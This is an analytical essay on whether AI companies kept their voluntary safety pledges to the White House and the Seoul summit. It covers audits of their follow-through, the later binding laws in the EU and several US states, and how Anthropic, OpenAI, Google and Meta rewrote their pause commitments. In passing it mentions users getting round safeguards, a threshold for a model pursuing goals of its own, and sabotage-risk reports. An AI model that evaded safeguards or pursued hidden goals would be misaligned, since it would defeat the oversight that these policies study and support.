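# Do Broken Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Undermine Later Binding Rules?

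## The pledges, the later laws and what credibility means

Since 2023 the largest AI companies have made public promises to governments about how they will test, secure and report on their most capable systems. These promises are voluntary commitments, or pledges, and a company that breaks one faces no legal penalty for the breach itself. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties or orders. Companies have kept some pledges, missed others and rewritten a few. The European Union and three American states have begun to impose binding rules on the same companies, often on the same subjects. It is an open question whether the mixed record of the pledges weakens those rules or strengthens the case for them.

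### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, for a total of sixteen. Under the text, which appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

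1. test models by red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), with both staff and outsiders, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication;
2. share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy;
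4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

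Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to prioritise research. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They found no usable criteria in the text, so they had to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. They also point out that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

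The scope was also narrow, at least at first. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed behind the leaders could keep releasing models without having to report on any of them. Wang and colleagues note that for the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model the signing company itself had produced.

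The administration intended the pledges to lead to binding law. The companies stated their intention to keep the commitments in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the introduction to the White House text describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Two months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges an "important bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments had to lead to binding regulation.

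Congress still has not passed a law on the most advanced models to replace the pledges, which stayed in place when President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded. The clause on how long the pledges last uses "intend", which is weaker than "promise". It also names no jurisdiction, so a company could argue that a California statute on similar subjects has already released it from part of what it told the White House.

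### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a further set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including nine that had also signed at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by 7 February 2025.

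*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, lists three outcomes. Companies are to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. They are to be accountable for doing so, which means assigning roles and resources inside the company. They are also to be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments.

The outcome on managing risk contains most of the detail. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explains how it will keep its models below them, and says what it will do if a model reaches one. The company also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. This is a pause commitment. Each company sets all this out in a safety framework, which the signatories promised to publish by the next summit, held in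 Paris in February 2025. This is the clearest deadline in either set of pledges.

The Seoul text gives companies considerable discretion. They set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. A company that loosens its framework and explains why has therefore arguably complied with the text, even if the result is less safe.

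The verdicts "kept" and "broken" are too coarse. A company may have met a pledge, met it late (for example, by publishing a framework in the summer of 2025), met it only minimally, or taken steps that no outsider can verify. It may also have rewritten the pledge or plainly broken it. Outsiders often cannot verify how well a company protects its model weights, because describing the defences in detail may help attackers.

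The Seoul text has no equivalent of the White House clause about later regulation, though several people who welcomed the text expected regulation to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. There were already doubts about follow-through. Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of four developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access for pre-release testing that they had agreed to six months earlier. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that when the magazine asked the responsible ministry about this and about mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the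 Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Binding rules and newer pledges since 2025

The EU dates below come from the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the state laws' effective dates come from the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties begin to apply to providers of the most advanced models.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, and announces it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).
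- 19 December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: New York's governor signs the final version of the RAISE Act, which the law firm Davis Polk describes in *New York joins California*.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump orders officials to create a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models.
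- 6 July 2026: Illinois's governor signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with the first American requirement of yearly independent audits, as Dougherty (2026) reported.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of the most advanced models.
- 4 August 2026: Leading companies agree to the federal evaluation framework, which the administration keeps secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).
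- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits, the subject of Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).
- 1 January 2027: The New York and Illinois laws take effect, except for the Illinois audit requirement, which starts a year later.

### Four meanings of credibility

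People who call a rule credible may mean any of four things, and a broken promise can weaken one while strengthening another.

They may mean that companies expect enforcement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. Yet the Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its other powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A company has to guess how long that dialogue would last. It may also have noticed that EU lawmakers postponed a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

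Or they may mean that companies comply, so that their conduct matches what the rule requires. The RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it is not yet in force, so the closest available evidence is how companies have handled the similar promise they made in Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

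Compliance is weaker evidence that a pledge worked than it seems, because a company can comply without changing anything. OpenAI had adopted its framework the year before it signed in Seoul, so signing cannot have caused the adoption. This is a selection effect, since those who sign are often those who would have acted anyway. The extreme case among states is a paper treaty, which governments join without changing what they do, even though every party may comply perfectly.

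A rule can also be politically credible, meaning that lawmakers and the public support it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Illinois act passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5.

The remaining question is whether the rule demands something substantial. New York's governor proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with the wording of California's weaker law, and legislators then bargained some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). California's law is itself modest, since much of it codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes. Illinois offers some evidence that more demanding rules can also attract broad support. Its act added an audit requirement that the other two states lack, and no one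 in the House voted against it.

### Four answers and what would count for each

The most pessimistic view is that companies learn from broken pledges that they can ignore rules. A company misses a deadline, nothing happens, its rivals notice, and all of them come to expect that they can ignore the law too. This is part of a wider process called norm erosion, in which a shared standard weakens as violations go unpunished, as violators justify them openly, or as others copy them. Evidence for this view would include companies citing a rival's breach as their reason for dropping a safeguard, or pledge-breakers later violating binding rules more often than pledge-keepers. The second kind of evidence would need careful interpretation, because a careless company may break both its promises and the law without having learned anything from the promises. If companies that ignored their pledges obey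 the law once fines apply, that would count against the view.

Others draw nearly the opposite lesson, that broken pledges prove the need for law. On this view, broken pledges increase political support for binding rules. Evidence for this would include legislators citing particular broken promises when they argue for a bill, or experiments in which people who read about a failed pledge favour regulation more than people who did not. Expert calls for regulation are not enough on their own, since Scharre and Bengio both made them in the week the companies signed, before there was any record to judge.

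Pledges may also delay, weaken or replace law, an effect called forestalling. Companies have a motive to try this when they face a regulatory threat, meaning they see a chance that a binding rule will follow if they do not act voluntarily. The best evidence of forestalling would be a bill that had the votes, or nearly had them, until its supporters dropped it and gave a pledge as the reason. The September 2026 accord is harder to interpret. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, but also reports that the president opposed such legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, so there might have been no federal law even without the accord. Pledges can forestall law even when companies keep them. A kept pledge might delay a law for longer than a broken one, because fewer people would complain.

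The remaining answer is that pledges shape what the law requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus across several state bills on laws built around published safety frameworks, which companies also promised in Seoul. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's version, in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims about it. Statutory wording that matches the pledges would support this answer, as would testimony from drafters that they started from company frameworks. Evidence that lawmakers took the design from older safety laws in other industries, and would have written much the same text without any AI pledges, would count against it. A law that holds companies to their own frameworks turns a broken promise into a legal violation, but a company that can rewrite its framework whenever it likes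 can also reduce its legal duty.

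## Did companies do what they promised the White House and the Seoul summit?

AI companies have broken some, but not all, of their safety promises. Six of the twenty companies that have joined the Seoul commitments had still published no safety framework when outsiders last checked, which is a clear breach. The White House commitments are harder to judge because companies have documented roughly half of what they promised, and there is no public evidence either way for most of the rest.

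### How Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no indicators to all sixteen signatories. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score by choosing what to disclose. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at the time, such as OpenAI's o1 or Amazon's Nova. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had met it, and 0 otherwise.

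Two members of the team scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest until it settled on a score for each. This agreement is decent but not excellent, since two people who each gave a 1 to a random half of the items would agree about 50% of the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. For example, reasonable people could differ on what a company must do to "advance privacy".

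The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments differ widely:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every danger on the White House's list |
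| Sharing information | 53% | All sixteen got a point for joining a US government consortium; two got the point for sharing non-public information with government |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The figure depends on how one treats Palantir |
| Rewarding outsiders who find faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Watermarking | 92% | Half the companies got full marks because they make no audio or images |
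| Reporting on new models | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do; five published adequate safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | The wording was so broad that the scorers credited any constructive step |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The 92% for watermarking is partly due to automatic points. Eight of the sixteen companies had no models that produce audio or images, and each automatically got all four points. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Palantir also got three automatic points for protecting model weights because, as far as the scorers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Leaving these 35 automatic points out of the calculation lowers the overall average to just under 50%.

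The scorers were also lenient about contradictory behaviour. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption. Wang and colleagues note that this encryption hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it.

### What a zero means

In other respects the scores are probably too harsh, as with the indicator on insider threats. The White House commitments include a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way of catching employees who might steal or leak a model. A company gets the point if its documents show that it runs such a programme for its models or AI services. Google scored 0 because the scorers found no clear indication that it did so for its Gemini models. Anthropic scored 1 because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme.

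Google may well have had such a programme, but it never promised the White House that it would describe one in public. Salesforce also scored 0, although it sells insider-threat detection to its customers, because it did not say whether it used the service to protect its own AI systems. The indicator therefore measures whether a company mentioned a programme, so an outsider learns very little from either score about how safe the weights are.

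The same thing happened with red-teaming. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and got no point for them, because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, promised any disclosure. But they argue that companies could reveal more without weakening their security, because at least one company satisfied each of the security indicators. This is a good argument for more openness, but it does not show that companies broke the other seven commitments by not disclosing what they did.

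Some of the zeros are firmer evidence of failure than others. Of the 224 in the score table, 40 are for public reporting, where the promise was to publish, though the narrow scope of the July 2023 text may excuse some of these. Another 16 belong to the eight companies with no visible scheme for rewarding outsiders who report problems with their AI systems. These companies probably had no scheme, because one only works if outsiders know about it. Together, these make 56 probable failures, a quarter of all the zeros.

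The White House text lets a company keep its promise on rewards by either creating a new scheme or extending an existing one to its AI systems, but the audit scores these separately. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did one of the two and got half marks. If either is enough, half of the companies kept this promise, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

### Which of the audit's figures to use

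The paper's average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the main text. The difference comes from three points that Palantir received automatically. The companies earned 11 of 48 possible points (22.9%) if those three are counted and 8 of 48 (17%) if they are not. The main text also states that eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. This is consistent only with the 17% figure, because the 22.9% figure includes a perfect score for Palantir. The lower figure also makes more sense because Palantir did not earn its points by protecting model weights.

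The overall average has a smaller problem of the same kind. It is given as 54% in the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues, and as 53.3% in the main text. The company scores listed in the main text average 52.5%, because the list leaves out Palantir's automatic points and gives Scale AI one point fewer than the score table does. These discrepancies do not change the order of the leading companies or any conclusion here, but a difference of one or two percentage points is too small to read much into.

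### Whether signing made a difference

The six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%.

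These findings are almost the same because the July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average, so there is little evidence that signing early mattered in itself.

Membership also raised the scores directly. Two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies, and the scorers generally treated membership of the Forum as sufficient evidence for both. This accounts for up to 7 points of the 33-percentage-point gap between members and other companies. Much of the remaining gap may come from resources. Most members are very large, and all of them had staff who wrote long technical reports and policy documents, which earn points in the audit.

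None of this shows what the companies would have done if they had never signed. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' behavior before July 2023, or score any company that did not sign. They suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Testing whether the pledges changed anything would require at least a before-and-after comparison, and preferably a group of similar companies that never signed.

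An earlier check also relied on what the companies chose to say. A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information and public reporting, according to Wang and colleagues. These findings broadly agree with the later audit.

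### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that have published one. METR counted twelve in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, and still counted twelve that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the signatories, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

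In the table below, "on time" means that a finished framework existed by the March 2025 count.

| Signatory | What it published | Result | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On time | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | On time | June 2026 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | On time | December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | On time | December 2025 |
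| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | On time | June 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | On time | December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | On time | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On time | December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | On time | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | On time | December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | On time | June 2026 |
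| xAI | Risk Management Framework, only a draft at the deadline | Late | June 2026 |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance | Thin | December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | A framework for AI that runs on its devices | Thin | December 2025 |
| 01.ai | None | Nothing published | December 2025 |
| Inflection | None | Nothing published | December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | Nothing published | December 2025 |
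| Mistral AI | None | Nothing published | June 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Nothing published | December 2025 |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | None | Nothing published | June 2026 |

The number of companies that had published stayed at twelve between March and December 2025. Those twelve published by the deadline or very soon afterwards, and the rest seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

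Mistral and Z.ai committed the two clearest breaches, because both still develop leading models and were more than a year past the deadline. Z.ai's breach became more serious in June 2026, when it released GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a developer that discovers a danger after release cannot withdraw the model.

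Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but it may have written one for its EU regulator. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework if their models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. If Mistral wrote one, it took a duty connected to a law more seriously than a free-standing pledge, but outsiders cannot confirm that it did.

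The Future of Life Institute also assessed two Chinese companies that did not sign in Seoul, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and neither has published a framework. Signing made no visible difference among the three Chinese developers in its index, while five of the six American and European signatories in the index did publish. Three companies are far too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that a company's home country and rivals may matter more than whether it signed.

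### How much the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework and still not keep its promise. In February 2025 the Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories on the Seoul commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

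This standard is stricter than the one in the table, which counts nine of the original sixteen companies as on time and seven as not. If ten fell short of the stricter standard, they must include at least three of those nine. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Its grades are one organisation's judgement from the month of the deadline.

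Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

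The team's findings on risk tolerance are the most relevant to the Seoul promise to set risk thresholds. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, which makes it very hard to show afterwards that a company exceeded its own threshold. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development. Meta promised to protect its models only as far as was commercially practicable, and Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

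The 18% figure is not a fair measure of how much of the Seoul pledge companies kept. The signatories never agreed to match the nuclear industry, and Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what the documents contain, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires.

Evidence about what companies do under their frameworks is weaker still. The Future of Life Institute (2025) rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented and found the extent of implementation at Meta unclear. Its 2026 index rated Meta's framework as substantially implemented and xAI's as in progress. But Meta answered the institute's questionnaire for 2026 and xAI did not, so the change may reflect who replied rather than any change in what the companies did.

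### Three disputes

Critics have also accused companies of breaking particular promises. In each of the three disputes that received the most attention, the exact wording or timing of the promise matters a great deal.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a short card in mid-April and added more detail at the end of the month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including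 the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

The accusation against Google is stronger under the White House text than under the Seoul text. Google promised at the White House to report on each significant public release, whereas the Seoul text promised transparency only in general terms and set no deadline for reporting on a model. Calling the model "experimental" is a weak defense under the White House text, because the report is meant to inform people about a model they can already use. Google did eventually publish a report, so it is fairest to say that the report was late and, at first, thin on detail.

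xAI's case is simpler. It published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, and said that it would issue a revised version within three months. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The three months passed with neither a new version nor a public explanation. In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, and the final framework followed in August. xAI therefore missed both the Seoul deadline, if a draft does not count, and the later one that it had set for itself.

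The third dispute is about giving the British institute access to models before release. Companies agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, so it is not part of the White House or Seoul commitments, although critics often mention all three together. When Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the developers had not yet given this access, the companies did not deny there was a problem. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to do in practice. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected that companies could not go through a separate process in every country.

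Access later improved, at least at some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the British institute's American counterpart access to new models before and after release, and Wang and colleagues gave only these two signatories the point for sharing information with government. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But according to press reports, the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after Google had released it. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have kept the promise late and Google only inconsistently. A company can give access to one model and withhold the next without breaking any written rule.

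### A count by category

The table below sorts both sets of pledges by follow-through. The Seoul column counts companies and covers only the promise to publish a framework. The White House column counts the 480 scores in the audit, so the numbers in the two columns are not directly comparable.

In the Seoul column, at least three of the eleven companies under "met" would move to "thin" on the Midas Project's stricter test. A company that published a framework and later rewrote it stays under "met", although the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pause commitments. The count excludes alleged breaches of California's SB 53 because that law makes following a framework a legal duty.

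| Follow-through | Seoul: published a framework (20 companies) | White House: indicators (480 scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 11 | 221 |
| Late | 1 | not scored |
| Thin | 2 | not scored |
| Unverifiable | 0 | 168 |
| Broken, or probably so | 6 | 56 |
| Credited automatically | 0 | 35 |

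## Safety promises that companies kept, rewrote or withdrew

A company can also get out of a promise by rewriting it. The pause commitment is the best test case because several leading developers made one, keeping it could make them fall behind competitors, and one of them has openly withdrawn it. If one company's retreat causes others to retreat, the effect should be visible in what happens to these commitments.

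### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model gained a certain ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

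Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but it also had to press the US government to regulate. From then on the pause commitment depended on what rivals did, but the clause was in a footnote and many readers thought the commitment was firm.

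Anthropic also missed some of its own requirements. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists four small shortfalls in the policy's first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. Its explanation that the short interval led to rushed testing is plausible, but an outsider still sees a company miss a requirement and then relax it. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

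Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, which is the best evidence that the policy changed its behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better classifiers to meet the standard. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

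That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The earlier text had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, but Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and much less from employees stealing the model. This may well be right, but the promise Anthropic kept was slightly weaker than the one it had made.

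### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers what seems the most likely situation,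 in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless.

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but it relies on what Anthropic expected rivals to do. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen".

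Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the end. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

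The ambiguity is well documented, but it is a better reason to redesign the thresholds than to drop the pause, since Anthropic had acted under the same uncertainty in 2025. The complaint about governments also needs qualifying. In the same announcement, Anthropic credits California, New York and the EU with starting to require safety frameworks, and counts this as a success of the policy. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help impose safeguards too hard for one company to implement alone, and a duty to publish a framework does not do that.

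Williams and Freund also report the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 is meant to make such admissions easier. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it is supposed to admit when a model poses significant risk, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. In April 2026 it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it already had that freedom and the clarification adds no obligation.

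### Whether this was a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a commitment that nobody will follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the Risk Reports, which include some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a scandal, and a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They do not expect a report that admits high risk and justifies release anyway to get the same attention.

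Some critics say Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund largely accept this criticism, because the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it. Other critics argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments".

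On the public evidence, Anthropic revised this promise rather than broke it. It followed its own amendment procedure, published its reasons, and acted before any model had, in its judgement, reached the levels where the hardest safeguards would apply. The timing is open to criticism, however. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic still published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

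Anthropic also signed a separate pause commitment in Seoul. Rewriting its own policy does not cancel that promise to governments, although the Seoul text leaves companies so much discretion that Anthropic could argue it still complies. But version 3.0 of the policy allows Anthropic to judge that the risk across the industry is high and still continue, partly on the ground that its own models add little to that risk. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the Seoul promise.

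### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document", so it never promised to keep the text unchanged. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a commitment to pause, but OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate and when the halt ends.

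The same version added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would be much stronger if someone other than OpenAI checked them. Fortune (2025) described the clause somewhat more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

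| Date | Company | Position on pausing or on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Must halt at Critical, but may lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones |
| By the end of 2025 | Google | Warns that its adoption of safeguards may depend on other companies |
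| By the end of 2025 | Meta | Promises to protect its models only as far as is commercially practicable |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the general pause commitment |

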